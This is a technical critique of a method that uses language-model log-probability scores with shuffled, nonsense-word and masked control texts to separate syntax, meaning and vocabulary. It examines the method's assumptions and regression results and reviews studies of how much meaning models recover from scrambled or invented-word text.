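One of Ratkovic's examples fits neither description. It pairs "The director praised the outstanding performance" with "He yarped to catch the departing tramper". The nonsense版 sentence replaces the opening noun phrase with a pronoun, adds an infinitive and includes real content words such as "catch" and "departing". A control like this changes both form and meaning, so it can't separate them. Ratkovic doesn't report how often the model's nonsense sentences kept the structure of the originals.

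The model then reads each version of the remark with the same contexts, so any difference in score comes from the change to the remark. But the model wrote those contexts from the original remark, with instructions to capture its essence. If a context describes how mesmerizing the soundtrack was, that meaning is still in the model's input after placeholders replace the remark.

For each version and context, Ratkovic assembles the texts in two orders:

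- remark, context, outcome text
- outcome text, context, remark

The model scores both orders after a prompt about the "naturalness and coherence" of the sentence, and the analysis uses the higher score. Using only the higher score can hide differences between versions. In an invented example, the original remark scores −20 in the natural order and −22 in reverse, while the shuffled control scores −24 and −21.5. The gap in the natural order is 4 nats, but the recorded scores are −20 and −21.5, a gap of only 1.5. The reverse order is also poorly suited to testing whether a remark makes a *later* reply more probable.

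The scoring is also ambiguous. Ratkovic's formula defines the score as the log-probability of the outcome text alone, given the remark and context, but the pseudocode passes the whole assembled passage to the model without specifying which tokens count. If they all count, a shuffled remark would lower the score simply because the remark itself is improbable, even if it didn't change the probability of the outcome text.

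To compare two versions, Ratkovic defines a ratio:

P(outcome | original, context) / P(outcome | control, context)

In the earlier train example, the original remark raised the reply's score by 1.2 nats more than the shuffled control did, so the reply was about 3.3 times as probable after the original as after the control. Ratkovic likens this ratio to the indirect effect in a mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate variable, here the context. He adds that it isn't a formal causal effect, because every manipulation happens inside the model.

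The final analysis is a regression of the original's scores on the controls' scores:

log P(outcome | original, context) = β0
+ β1 · log P(outcome | shuffled, context)
+ β2 · log P(outcome | nonsense-word, context)
+ β3 · log P(outcome | masked, context)
+ other terms + error

The other terms can include recorded characteristics of the texts and random effects, which give each text, speaker or conversation its own baseline. If β1 is 0.2, an outcome text that scores 1 nat higher after the shuffled control scores 0.2 nats higher after the original, holding the other two control scores constant. The same outcome text appears on both sides of the equation, which makes such a coefficient harder to interpret.

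Ratkovic expects his controls to have nonzero coefficients, which he interprets as the contributions of syntax, meaning and vocabulary to the prediction. Epidemiologists, by contrast, hope that a negative control exposure will have a coefficient of zero.

The pseudocode averages the scores over contexts before the regression, which would leave one row for each pair of texts, but the equation keeps a separate row for each context. The reported results seem to follow the equation, since the toy study has 100 observations from 10 pairs.

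### What the method assumes

Ratkovic states three assumptions that connect the scores to differences between texts. In these assumptions, an "event" is membership of a group in the two-sample test and the presence of a predictor text in the regression. E and E′ stand for two different events.

Overlap requires the same contexts to be possible under both events:

support(context | text, E) = support(context | text, E′)

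The support is the set of contexts with a probability above zero. Ratkovic considers this assumption mild because a language model can write almost any string, although drawing only from the 50 most probable tokens rules out many strings.

Weak ignorability requires the event to make no further difference to the score once the context is fixed:

score(text, context, E) = score(text, context, E′)

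The context must therefore contain everything about the event that affects the score. This is reasonable in the two-sample test, where the model scores a text in a context without any other information about its group, but it is hard to reconcile with the regression. If the context already contained everything relevant about the remark, replacing the remark with a shuffled or masked version wouldn't change the score, and the controls would measure nothing.

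Injectivity requires different distributions of scores to give different final summaries. An average doesn't generally have this property. For example, scores of −4 and −6 have the same average as two scores of −5. Ratkovic concludes from the three assumptions that if two events have different summaries, their distributions of texts also differ. Injectivity seems more important for the opposite inference, from equal summaries to equal distributions.

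None of these assumptions is about the controls. They don't require a nonsense-word control to lack meaning, or a shuffled control to lack grammatical information but keep everything else. So they include no counterpart to the exclusion restriction or comparability, the two conditions that make a negative control informative.

This may be because Ratkovic bases his controls on knockoffs, artificial variables that statisticians use to decide which predictors matter. A knockoff imitates a real predictor's relationships with the other predictors but adds no information about the outcome once we know the real ones. Ratkovic cites two papers on knockoffs but none of the epidemiological literature on negative controls. Knockoffs have strict requirements of their own, and whether generated texts meet them is a separate question.

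Most of Ratkovic's theory concerns the precision of the estimates. He divides the error into variation between texts, variation between contexts, and a bias that arises when the same text both produces a context and fills it. The regression avoids this bias because the contexts come from the predictor texts and the scores from the outcome texts. In the two-sample test, Ratkovic shows that repeating the random splits can partly substitute for generating more contexts, which takes more computation.

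Under further conditions, the estimates follow a normal distribution in large samples, which justifies the usual standard errors and p-values. Ratkovic acknowledges that it isn't clear whether language model scores meet these conditions, particularly if extreme scores are common. He suggests rank-based methods as an alternative and recommends that researchers routinely test whether their results change with the generation settings. But even a correct standard error describes only the uncertainty in a coefficient, not whether the coefficient measures grammar or meaning.

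### Film remarks and capital cities

Ratkovic first tried the regression on ten remarks about films. He paired each with a related outcome text and, in a separate analysis, with an unrelated fact about a capital city. For example, he paired "I love this movie" with the related text "The acting was great" and the unrelated fact "The capital of Pakistan is Islamabad". Ratkovic calls the facts about capitals placebo outcomes. They are the closest thing in his study to an epidemiologist's negative control outcome, because praise for a film does not affect which city is the capital of Pakistan.

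The table of results gives these coefficients, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Ratkovic's row label | Control it refers to | Film outcomes | Capital-city outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic baseline | Nonsense-word | 0.369 (0.054) | 0.287 (0.068) |
| Syntactic baseline | Shuffled | 0.478 (0.114) | 0.018 (0.122) |
| Lexical baseline | Masked | 0.359 (0.122) | 0.687 (0.109) |
| Constant | None | 2.918 (1.130) | 0.745 (1.037) |

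All the control coefficients are significant at the 1% level except the one of 0.018. If the row label is right, the shuffled control stops predicting the score when the outcome is a capital city. But Ratkovic writes in the text that the shuffled control remains significant in both cases and that the nonsense-word control stops predicting the score. The table's caption matches the text.

The most likely explanation is that the first two row labels in the toy table are swapped. Ratkovic's equation and the table for his study of conversations both list the shuffled control first, the nonsense-word control second and the masked control third. If the toy table's rows follow the same order, the 0.018 belongs to the nonsense-word control, which matches the text.

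On this reading, the shuffled control has coefficients of 0.369 and 0.287, and the nonsense-word control has 0.478 and 0.018. Ratkovic concludes that one well-formed sentence makes another more likely whatever the topic, and that only the film outcomes show a truly semantic relationship. But a shuffled sentence isn't well formed, so its coefficient of 0.287 is odd evidence for the influence of grammar. Only the nonsense-word control keeps the grammar intact, and it stops predicting, with a coefficient of 0.018.

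If the row labels are correct, the numbers fit Ratkovic's explanation better. The nonsense-word control keeps the sentence's grammar and still predicts the scores of sentences about capitals. The shuffled control keeps words about films, which are useful only when the outcome is also about films. The explanation in the text would then be right but applied to the wrong controls. The finding about form and meaning depends on which label belongs to which row.

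The masked control's coefficient nearly doubles for the capital cities, from 0.359 to 0.687. Ratkovic suggests that the model relies on its prior when the remark contains no useful information. That seems plausible, since "The capital of France is Paris" should be about as probable after a row of placeholders as after a comment on cinematography.

The fall from 0.478 to 0.018 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference is about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the two regressions as independent. But the film and capital-city outcomes differ in form as well as topic. The three capital-city sentences that Ratkovic prints all follow the template "The capital of X is Y", while the film outcomes vary in structure. This difference in form could also affect how closely the scores under different versions of the remark follow one another.

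Ratkovic reports only the regression coefficients, not how much more the original remark raised the score of each kind of outcome than each control did. If the method works, this difference should be large for the film outcomes and close to zero for the capitals.

### Conversations about a card puzzle

The main application uses DeliData, a collection of conversations in which groups solve a card selection task. Each utterance serves as the predictor text for the next one.

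Ratkovic wanted to test a theory by the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, who proposed that people in conversation come to share words, grammar and ideas, a process they called interactive alignment. When this shared understanding breaks down, the speakers have to repair it. Ratkovic expected speakers to rely on predictable sentence structures during these repairs.

The regression includes random effects for each utterance, conversation and speaker, and allows each conversation to have its own trend over time. Ratkovic then tested whether the controls' coefficients change as a conversation progresses, when two speakers already agree, and when they have just reached or lost agreement, which he calls a shift in consensus.

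| Control | Coefficient with no interactions | Change after a shift in consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.200 (0.006) | 0.045 (0.013) |
| Nonsense-word | 0.158 (0.006) | −0.008 (0.014) |
| Masked | 0.425 (0.015) | 0.006 (0.034) |

The 7,390 observations probably cover far fewer pairs of utterances, because the regression estimates a random effect for each utterance as well as an error for each row, which normally requires several rows per utterance. Those rows would come from different contexts, though Ratkovic doesn't report how many contexts the model wrote for each pair.

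All three controls predict the scores under the original utterance. In the regression that allows for shifts, the shuffled control's coefficient is 0.189 without a shift and 0.234 after one, about a quarter higher. The increase is similar whether the speakers have just reached agreement (0.052) or just lost it (0.037). Neither the progress of the conversation nor existing agreement significantly changes any of the three coefficients.

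Ratkovic interprets this as evidence of repair, arguing that speakers rely more on predictable syntax after a shift in consensus, which helps them return to a shared understanding. Because the other two coefficients hardly change, he concludes that speakers mainly adjust their syntax, not their meaning or vocabulary.

The increase of 0.045 probably isn't due to chance. It is about 3.5 standard errors from zero and would remain significant after correcting for the nine interactions that Ratkovic tested across the three circumstances. The overall case for including shifts in the regression is more mixed, based on AIC and BIC, two criteria for judging whether a better fit justifies the extra coefficients. The regression with shifts is better by 4.4 points on AIC, but the one without them is better by 23 points on BIC, which penalizes extra coefficients more heavily.

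The evidence that vocabulary plays no part is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the masked control's coefficient runs from about −0.06 to 0.07, which includes a change as large as the shuffled control's. For the nonsense-word control, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.02, so a change that large is unlikely.

The contexts may also have influenced the result. In the prompt, Ratkovic describes a two-person discussion, although the conversations involve groups, and asks for comments on the influence of group consensus for every utterance. The model may have written different kinds of contexts for utterances that follow a shift, since some of those utterances presumably mention agreement or disagreement. Rerunning the analysis with a neutral prompt would show whether the prompt affected the result.

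Message length could produce the same pattern. A one-word message such as "Agreed" is identical to its shuffled version, and a message of two different words stays the same half the time. If people write shorter messages just after they reach or lose agreement, the scores under the original and the shuffled control will be closer together. The shuffled control's coefficient could then rise without any change in how people use grammar. Ratkovic's regression doesn't include message length, so it can't rule this out.

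Even if length didn't cause the increase, the result is ambiguous. The original utterance's scores follow those of its scrambled version more closely after a shift, which could mean that word order matters less at these moments, not more.

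## Does text stripped of its words or its order still carry meaning?

The exclusion restriction for Ratkovic's controls means a model can't recover the remark's meaning from the nonsense-word version or its sentence structure from the shuffled version. Researchers can test this by checking how much of the original a model recovers from each version. In 2026, the strongest models recovered a surprising amount of meaning from long passages of nonsense. It is much less clear that a small scoring model could do the same with a short remark.

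### Translating nonsense into English

To separate syntax from meaning, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) used sentences containing pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning of their own. But these sentences also contain word endings, punctuation and function words such as "the", "of" and "she", and these may convey some of the meaning.

*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) measured how much meaning a model can recover from text whose content words have been replaced. The study used 150 passages, averaging 557 tokens, from podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction. A program replaced the stem of each content word with a random invented one and kept the original ending, so that "walked" might become "clirsed". It left function words, punctuation, capital letters and numerals unchanged,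 and used the same invented word for the same original throughout a passage. The invented words closely resembled few English words. Lupyan and Yang then asked GPT-5.1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, to translate each passage into ordinary English.

The translations could be very close to the originals. One nonsense text began, "At the ghybe of the swuint, we are haiveed to Wourge Phrear-gwurr". Its translation began, "At the start of the story, we meet a man, Chow", and the original introduced a film character called Chow Mo-wan.

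Lupyan and Yang scored the translations by computing an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each original and each translation and measuring how similar the two were. Such measures usually take the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.59, with a range from 0.34 to 0.99. Because any two pieces of fiction are somewhat similar, Lupyan and Yang also compared each translation with a random passage from the same genre, and the average was 0.43. The difference of 0.16 is a better measure than the 0.59 of how much specific content the model recovered, and it is far too large to be due to chance.

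They repeated the experiment with five other ways of degrading the text:

| What the model received | Mean similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Every content word replaced with "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Invented words (the standard version) | 0.589 |
| Invented words, most punctuation removed | 0.560 |
| Auxiliary verbs replaced as well | 0.558 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions replaced as well | 0.499 |
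| Invented words, all lower case, numerals removed | 0.476 |

The first row is the most surprising because the average didn't fall when every content word became "BLANK", even though this hid which words recurred. Some passages became impossible to recover, but the model recovered others much better. On average, the invented words contributed almost nothing and the model relied on the surrounding text, so choosing nonsense words with even less meaning would not solve this problem.

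Replacing content words with random real words would not remove all of a text's meaning. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) swaps each content word for a random one of the same grammatical type, such as one past-tense verb for another. This breaks the usual associations between content words but leaves the function words and endings in place.

The last row suggests that some of the leakage is avoidable. Without capitals and numerals, the similarity was only about 0.05 above the 0.43 for random passages, though Lupyan and Yang calculated that baseline for the standard version. They didn't test the two changes separately, but removing the numerals may have mattered more, because replacing content words with "BLANK" also hides which ones had capitals, and it didn't lower the average similarity.

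Ratkovic's masked control should leak much less than the "BLANK" version, because it replaces the function words too.

### Memory, recognition and a blunt measure

The model might have memorized some of the passages during training. The best translation, at 0.99, was of an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen. Lupyan and Yang therefore compared nine unpublished student essays with nine texts on the same topics from sources in the training data. The average similarity was 0.69 for the texts the model had seen and 0.61 for the student essays. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a sizable effect of memorization.

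One essay, about Chow, did much better than its counterpart, with a similarity of 0.92 compared with 0.54 for a Wikipedia excerpt on the same subject. The model can't have worked out the name from grammar. Although the essay was new to it, it presumably recognized the plot of a film covered in its training data. It couldn't use such knowledge to reconstruct a remark about somebody's missed train.

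Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that the similarity measure is also ambiguous in the middle of its range. A translation with the right gist and the wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and a few correct details. In one example, the original describes an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture, but the model's translation has a young person playing near a path and "reaching at the small edge". Its similarity was 0.64, above the main experiment's average of 0.59. That average therefore doesn't mean that the model usually got the gist right.

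### How grammar narrows down meaning

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) explain these results with construction grammar, the theory that people learn a language as a large stock of patterns. These range from single words and idioms to abstract sentence templates, which have meanings too. Lupyan and Yang give the example "He sneezed the napkin off the table". "Sneeze" doesn't normally take an object, but readers understand from the pattern that the sneeze moved the napkin.

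The grammatical pattern of a single sentence fits many meanings. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could describe a man buying a used book or eating a toasted bagel. But when Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas put the sentence back into a paragraph of similar nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", close to the original "He dragged a second chair". Each sentence in the paragraph ruled out some interpretations of the others, leaving few.

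Small pieces of real content can narrow the possibilities further. In one test, the stripped text of a sports report published that day still contained the numbers 88 and 884. The model correctly recovered "88 receptions for 884 yards" but got the teams wrong. Another test used an online question about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. The model turned it into a question about the safety of MSG, a seasoning. After the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

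This argument suggests that Ratkovic's controls, being so short, should leak less than these passages. When Lupyan and Yang gave models the text one sentence at a time, the translations improved as the context grew. The sentence about the mare had a similarity of only 0.37 when the model saw it alone. A reader can learn little more from "The dask plin has vorbed" than that something has happened.

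Spoken language was also harder to translate than fiction or screenplays, which is reassuring for a study of conversations. But the easiest words to recover included "think", "know", "guess" and "want", which people often use when they deliberate. Ratkovic's prompt is to replace nouns, verbs and adjectives, so numerals might remain. That could be another problem in conversations about a card puzzle if the speakers refer to cards by number.

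Ratkovic's invented words could carry some of the original meaning, because a language model generated them with the original remark as input. For example, "blarptastic", which replaces "mesmerizing", ends like "fantastic" and sounds like praise. Lupyan and Yang's invented words avoid this problem because a program chose them at random. Drawing Ratkovic's at random from a list would also prevent it.

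### What a small scoring model can extract

Lupyan and Yang report in a footnote that only reasoning models succeeded at the translation task. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, couldn't do it at all. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, did it badly unless they could also reason. Ratkovic's scoring model, FLAN-T5-XXL, is instruction-tuned but has no reasoning training. It scores a text directly, without first reasoning about what the nonsense might mean, so it may extract far less meaning than GPT-5.1 did.

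But a model can fail to translate a passage and still respond to some of its meaning. Translation requires a specific English word for every gap, and a base model may not treat the request as an instruction. The nonsense violates the exclusion restriction if it makes a fitting reply even slightly more probable.

*Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) tests models without requiring them to follow instructions. The researchers filled sentence templates with random real words to produce sentences such as "She traded her the epicenter". They compared the model's internal representation of the verb with its representations of verbs typical of that template. If the template conveys giving, the representation of "traded" should move toward those of verbs of giving. That result would show that some meaning is present inside the model, but not whether it affects the probability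 of a reply.

A more direct test would use the scores themselves. For each remark, take the true reply and a decoy with the same grammar, the same length and words of similar frequency. For "Call a taxi", the decoy might be "Peel a carrot". Define the gain as the increase in a reply's score when a given text comes before it:

gain(reply, text) = log P(reply | text) − log P(reply)

The content that the nonsense version conveys is then the average, over many remarks, of

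gain(true reply, nonsense version) − gain(decoy, nonsense version)

Following an English-looking sentence raises the scores of both replies equally, so the subtraction removes that effect. The same calculation with the intact remark measures how much content there was to begin with. In an invented example, the intact remark raises the score of "Call a taxi" by 4.2 nats and that of "Peel a carrot" by 1.0, a difference of 3.2. The nonsense version raises them by 0.5 and 0.3, a difference of 0.2, so about 6% of the content would have survived.

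The test would have to use the same model, prompt and remark length as the main study, and leave out the generated contexts, which themselves convey the remark's meaning. An average near zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would support the exclusion restriction for that model but not for a stronger one.

### Putting shuffled words back in order

Shuffling a sentence keeps all its words, and often they fit together in only one sensible way. "Gone the has train last" is almost certainly "The last train has gone". *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which order matters more, because the same words can describe a hungry cat chasing a scared mouse or a scared mouse chasing a hungry cat. A shuffled control therefore hides the structure of some sentences much better than that of others.

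Recent models are only moderately good at restoring the order of scrambled text when asked. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,543 scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with a single correct order. Without written reasoning, the best model restored 31% of them, compared with about 4% for guessing among the 23 other possible orders. Asking for written reasoning helped eleven of the twelve models and raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62%. Models often explained an expression's meaning correctly even when they got the order wrong. Models can recall these set phrases from memory, so the results may not apply to ordinary sentences.

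In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models to turn shuffled versions of ordinary English sentences back into the originals. The models exactly restored about 23% of short spoken sentences (averaging 12 words) but only 1% of sentences from books (averaging 47). Exact matches understate what the models recovered from the short sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the original grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, the short sentences scored 0.18 when shuffled and 0.51 after restoration. The long sentences scored only 0.14 after restoration. These models had previously learned from scrambled text, so a model first trained on normal English might do better.

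An older result suggests that it would. Whitammer and colleagues used GPT-2 Small to calculate the probability of all 5,040 possible orders of a passage's last seven words. The true order was the most probable 83% of the time. Even this small model therefore captures enough about English to usually recover the word order of a short phrase, if a researcher uses it to compare every possible order.

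A scoring model reads the one random order it receives and doesn't make that comparison. Whitammer and colleagues measured the resulting loss using perplexity, the exponential of minus the average score per token. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The perplexity of the next word was 30.1 when the seven preceding words were in the correct order. It rose to 35.1 when the researchers weighted the possible orders by their probability, and to 177.1 when they treated all orders as equally likely. The loss was about 0.15 nats per token with the weighting and 1.77 without it. A model that sees a single random order does at least as badly, on average, as in the unweighted case. Some of this loss has little to do with syntax, because shuffling also moves the most recent and most informative words further away.

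Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used a design closer to Ratkovic's. Two small base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, scored a fixed stretch of 30 tokens after intact context and after the same context in random order. Across ten collections of text, intact context continued to improve the predictions up to about 1,000 tokens back, while adding more shuffled context made almost no difference at long range. Barenholtz shuffled the whole context each time, so every extension also scattered the nearby words further from the target. The result therefore doesn't show that distant words are useless out of order. He also left out distances below 10 tokens, where shuffling may change very little, and many of the remarks in a conversation are that short.

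These results suggest that a small scoring model recovers little of the lost syntax from a long shuffled text. This helps satisfy the exclusion restriction but weakens comparability. The shuffled control is supposed to preserve the influence of vocabulary, but if a model makes poor use of shuffled words, some of that influence is lost along with the syntax. The difference between the intact and shuffled scores would then overstate the importance of syntax.

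O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, offer a way to measure what a jumble still contains. They calculate the share of useful information that an alteration removes:

share removed = (loss with altered context − loss with intact context) / (loss with no extra context − loss with intact context)

The loss is minus the average score per token. A share of 0 means the alteration removed no information, and a share of 1 means the altered context was no better than no context. For predictions within 256 tokens of the altered text, shuffling all its words removed 41% of the information. Shuffling only within groups of three words removed 14%, and deleting everything except the nouns removed 20%.

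O'Connor and Andreas trained a separate model on each kind of altered text. When they instead altered the text only at test time, as Ratkovic does, most alterations hurt the model's predictions considerably more, partly because the model had never encountered such input. Altered text can thus contain information that an ordinary scoring model doesn't use. O'Connor and Andreas's formula would still work with FLAN-T5-XXL, but it would measure the information lost to that model rather than the information missing from the text.

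Several other findings that seem to show word order hardly matters have limited bearing on a fully shuffled remark. In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025), perplexity rose by only 0.02, from 3.688, but the change was very mild, moving just 1% of the tokens. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found that 75% to 90% of the correct answers from classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, stayed the same after shuffling. They attribute this to superficial cues, such as emotional keywords in a test of sentiment. The classifiers may not have needed the original order, so the result doesn't show that they recovered it.

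Shuffled text can also contain subtler traces of order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that models trained on shuffled text retained some information about the original order, because sentence length is statistically related to word frequency. They also found that many language tasks require word order.

### Asking a model to remove one property

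A researcher could ask a language model to rewrite a text without the property under study, which, unlike scrambling, would produce normal, readable English. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, tried this with 2,000 Amazon reviews, about half of them positive. They told GPT-4 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to make the reviews completely neutral while keeping all the other information.

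They then trained two classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, the first on the originals and the second on the rewritten versions. If the rewriting had worked, the second classifier would have been right about half the time.

| Version of the reviews | Accuracy for sentiment | Accuracy for product category |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4 | 0.899 | 0.951 |
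| Neutralized by Mistral 7B (best prompt) | 0.841 | 0.953 |
| Neutralized by GPT-4 (best prompt) | 0.757 | 0.945 |
| Neutralized by people | 0.800 | 0.842 |

GPT-4 removed sentiment best when it first listed the passages that expressed it and then rewrote the review. Even then, the classifier lost only about a third of its advantage over guessing. Human readers sometimes struggled to identify the sentiment in GPT-4's rewrites, but the classifier still found statistical traces of it. Those traces matter more for a negative control than a reader's impression does, because a scoring model could respond to them too.

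People did no better, although they rewrote only 152 reviews and their figure is very uncertain. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues suggest that sentiment may have "limited separability" from the rest of a review. For example, "The battery lasts forty minutes" contains no emotional language but probably comes from a negative review, and removing the sentiment completely would mean removing the fact.

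The researchers deliberately chose sentiment as a difficult case because it tends to run through a whole review, and they note that a name or an address should be easier to remove. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which might rewrite the reviews more thoroughly. A better model could find every emotional phrase, but it would still have to decide whether to keep factual details, such as the one about the battery, that may reveal the sentiment.

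Another method in the same study did remove the sentiment. It changed the embeddings instead of the texts, by subtracting the direction in which positive and negative reviews differed. Accuracy for sentiment fell to 0.524, while accuracy for product category stayed at 0.946. So the two properties can be separated in the embeddings, at least for a simple classifier. But there may be no actual review with the resulting embedding, so the method is hard to use when the control must be text that a model reads.

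### Contaminated controls or inseparable properties?

This leakage has two possible explanations. Perhaps form and meaning are distinct, and the controls still contain a little of what they should exclude. Or perhaps form and meaning can't be fully separated, in which case no control made of text could contain one without the other.

Research on models' neurons (individual computing units) gives the first interpretation some support. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the neurons that matter for hierarchical grammar, in which rules depend on how phrases nest inside one another. Many of the same neurons mattered for ordinary English and for sentences of invented words. The researchers concluded that these neurons respond mainly to grammatical structure and depend only slightly on meaning. This is evidence that models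 process grammar and meaning partly separately, but it doesn't show that grammar is uninformative about meaning, because other parts of the model could use grammatical information to infer what a sentence is about.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, also partly separated meaning from form. They described the rules of fictional languages to several models without examples. The rules made the correct output look unlike normal text, so a model that only followed familiar patterns would get it wrong. The models' output moved in the direction the instructions required, although performance varied widely. They conclude that an experiment can set meaning against surface patterns, but they see "no bright line" between the two. A negative control has to remove one of the two influences, which is harder than setting them against each other.

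Lupyan and Yang's results favor the second interpretation. They argue that a system capable of these translations can't keep syntax, word meaning and general knowledge separate. A simpler argument doesn't depend on how any model works. "The last train has gone" and "The last guest has left" have the same grammatical frame. If a program picks the invented words at random, either sentence could become "The last plin has vorbed". The nonsense sentence gives no reason to prefer trains to guests, except that one of them may be more common in that frame. Any meaning that survives random replacement must therefore come from the frame, which the control is supposed to keep.

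If the control still carries some meaning, its score includes part of meaning's effect, and subtracting it from the original's score underestimates how much meaning matters. Removing numerals, drawing the invented words at random and using short remarks should all reduce this error, and the test with decoy replies could measure what remains.

If form and meaning are inseparable, the score has no true division between them, so better controls can't bring us closer to one. Suppose the nonsense version of the train remark raises the reply's score by 0.5 nats, the shuffled version by 3.0 and the intact remark by 4.2. Grammar adds 0.5 nats without the real words but 1.2 nats with them. The extra 0.7 nats come from the combination, since we learn more from "last" and "gone" once we know that both describe the train. A researcher can assign those 0.7 nats to grammar, to the words or to neither,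 but the data give no reason to prefer any of these choices.

One solution is to define form as the entire frame, including whatever the frame suggests about the topic. A control with randomly chosen invented words then satisfies the exclusion restriction by definition, because "meaning" refers only to what the content words add to the frame. This quantity is coherent but narrower than what most people mean by the meaning of a remark.

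## What do the regression coefficients measure?

It would be unclear how to interpret the coefficients in Ratkovic's regression even if every control worked perfectly, so that shuffling removed all trace of word order and the invented words carried no trace of meaning. The coefficients depend on how probable the outcome text is to begin with, and on contexts that repeat what the remark said. Except where a source is named, the arguments and calculations that follow are this report's own.

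### The outcome text is on both sides of the equation

All four scores in a row of the regression are log-probabilities of the same outcome text. Long replies and replies full of rare words get low scores whatever comes before them. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests whether models' grammatical preferences persist when the words are rare, cites earlier evidence that word frequency affects estimates of surprisal (the negative of the log-probability). If "Yes" scores about −3 nats and a twenty-word explanation about −60, "Yes" will have the higher score after the original remark, after its shuffled version and after a sequence of placeholders. The scores will therefore be correlated across replies even if the remark makes no difference.

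Let b be the part of the score that belongs to the outcome text itself, and assume that the remark has no influence:

score after the original = b + e0

score after the shuffled control = b + e1

score after the nonsense-word control = b + e2

score after the masked control = b + e3

The e's are noise, meaning the accidental effects of a particular version, such as which invented words it contains. The noise doesn't come from randomness in the model's scoring, since a model gives the same input the same score every time. Let b have variance t across outcome texts, and let each e have variance s and be independent of everything else. Each score then has variance t + s, and any two scores have covariance t because they share only b.

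Ordinary regression chooses coefficients that satisfy one equation for each control. For the shuffled control, the equation is

(t + s)·β1 + t·β2 + t·β3 = t

The other two equations have the same form, so the three coefficients must be equal. Calling their common value β gives (s + 3t)·β = t, and therefore

β = t / (s + 3t)

With t = 9 and s = 1, each coefficient is 9/28, or about 0.32. In a sample of 100 independent observations, the standard error would be about 0.095, so a typical coefficient would be 3.4 standard errors from zero. The regression would also explain 87% of the variation in the original's scores. Anyone who interpreted these coefficients as Ratkovic does would conclude that syntax, meaning and vocabulary all contribute to the prediction, although the remark has no influence. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of numbers. Each coefficient is 0.25 if t equals s and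 approaches one third as t grows.

The coefficients for the film outcomes in Ratkovic's toy study are 0.369, 0.478 and 0.359. Each is within 1.4 standard errors of 0.32. They add up to 1.206, but the coefficients in this model always add up to less than 1, so the fit isn't perfect. The excess could be sampling error or a sign that the remark has some influence. To tell which, we would need to know how the errors in the three estimates are correlated, and the published table gives only their separate standard errors.

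The coefficients for the conversations are less equal, at 0.200, 0.158 and 0.425. The model can produce these too if some controls are noisier than others. In that case, the coefficient of each control is

(1 / its noise variance) / (1/t + the sum of 1 / noise variance over all three controls)

With t = 9 and noise variances of 9.8 for the shuffled control, 12.4 for the nonsense-word control and 4.6 for the masked control, the formula gives coefficients of 0.200, 0.158 and 0.425. The control that tracks b most closely gets the largest coefficient. This would plausibly be the masked control, since a row of placeholders varies only in length, while a random word order or an invented word can disturb the score in many ways.

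Including the masked control in the regression fully accounts for b, so that the other coefficients show what words and grammar add, only if the masked control measures b without noise. Its coefficient would then be 1, and the other two would be 0, if the remark had no influence. With even a little noise, the other two coefficients are positive even when the remark has no influence. For example, if the masked control's noise variance is 0.1 and the others' is 1, the coefficients are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and in a large enough sample all three will be significant.

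Random effects don't solve the problem either. Giving each utterance its own baseline may absorb some of b, but the four versions of a remark also share each generated context. If one context raises the reply's score by 3 nats and another raises it by 1, each of the four scores differs by about 2 nats between the two rows. A separate baseline for each utterance doesn't remove this variation, which has the same effect as variation in b.

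Hu and colleagues derived a similar result for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In their framework, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence is roughly log P(m), where m is the message, and that of the ungrammatical one is roughly log P(m) plus a term for the error and a constant. Because both include log P(m), they should correlate across pairs. Hu and colleagues found strong correlations in English and Chinese, which generally weakened when the two sentences were less similar in meaning. Ratkovic's scores share even more, since they are all for the same sentence.

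The statistical significance of the three controls is therefore not evidence that grammar, meaning or vocabulary influences the reply. A change in a coefficient between two conditions is harder to dismiss, because a shared baseline alone gives no reason to expect one. But the coefficients also change whenever the noise in any one control changes, so the cause of the change still has to be established.

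### A context that repeats the remark

The generated contexts restate the original remark and stay in place when a control replaces it. Suppose that a context repeating the news about the last train raises the score of "Call a taxi" by 2.0 nats, and that the remark itself adds another 0.3. Contexts written from a row of placeholders contain no such news and add nothing. If the reply scores −10.0 without any of this information, the four possible combinations are:

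| | Context written from the original | Context written from the placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| **Original remark** | −7.7 | −9.7 |
| **Placeholders** | −8.0 | −10.0 |

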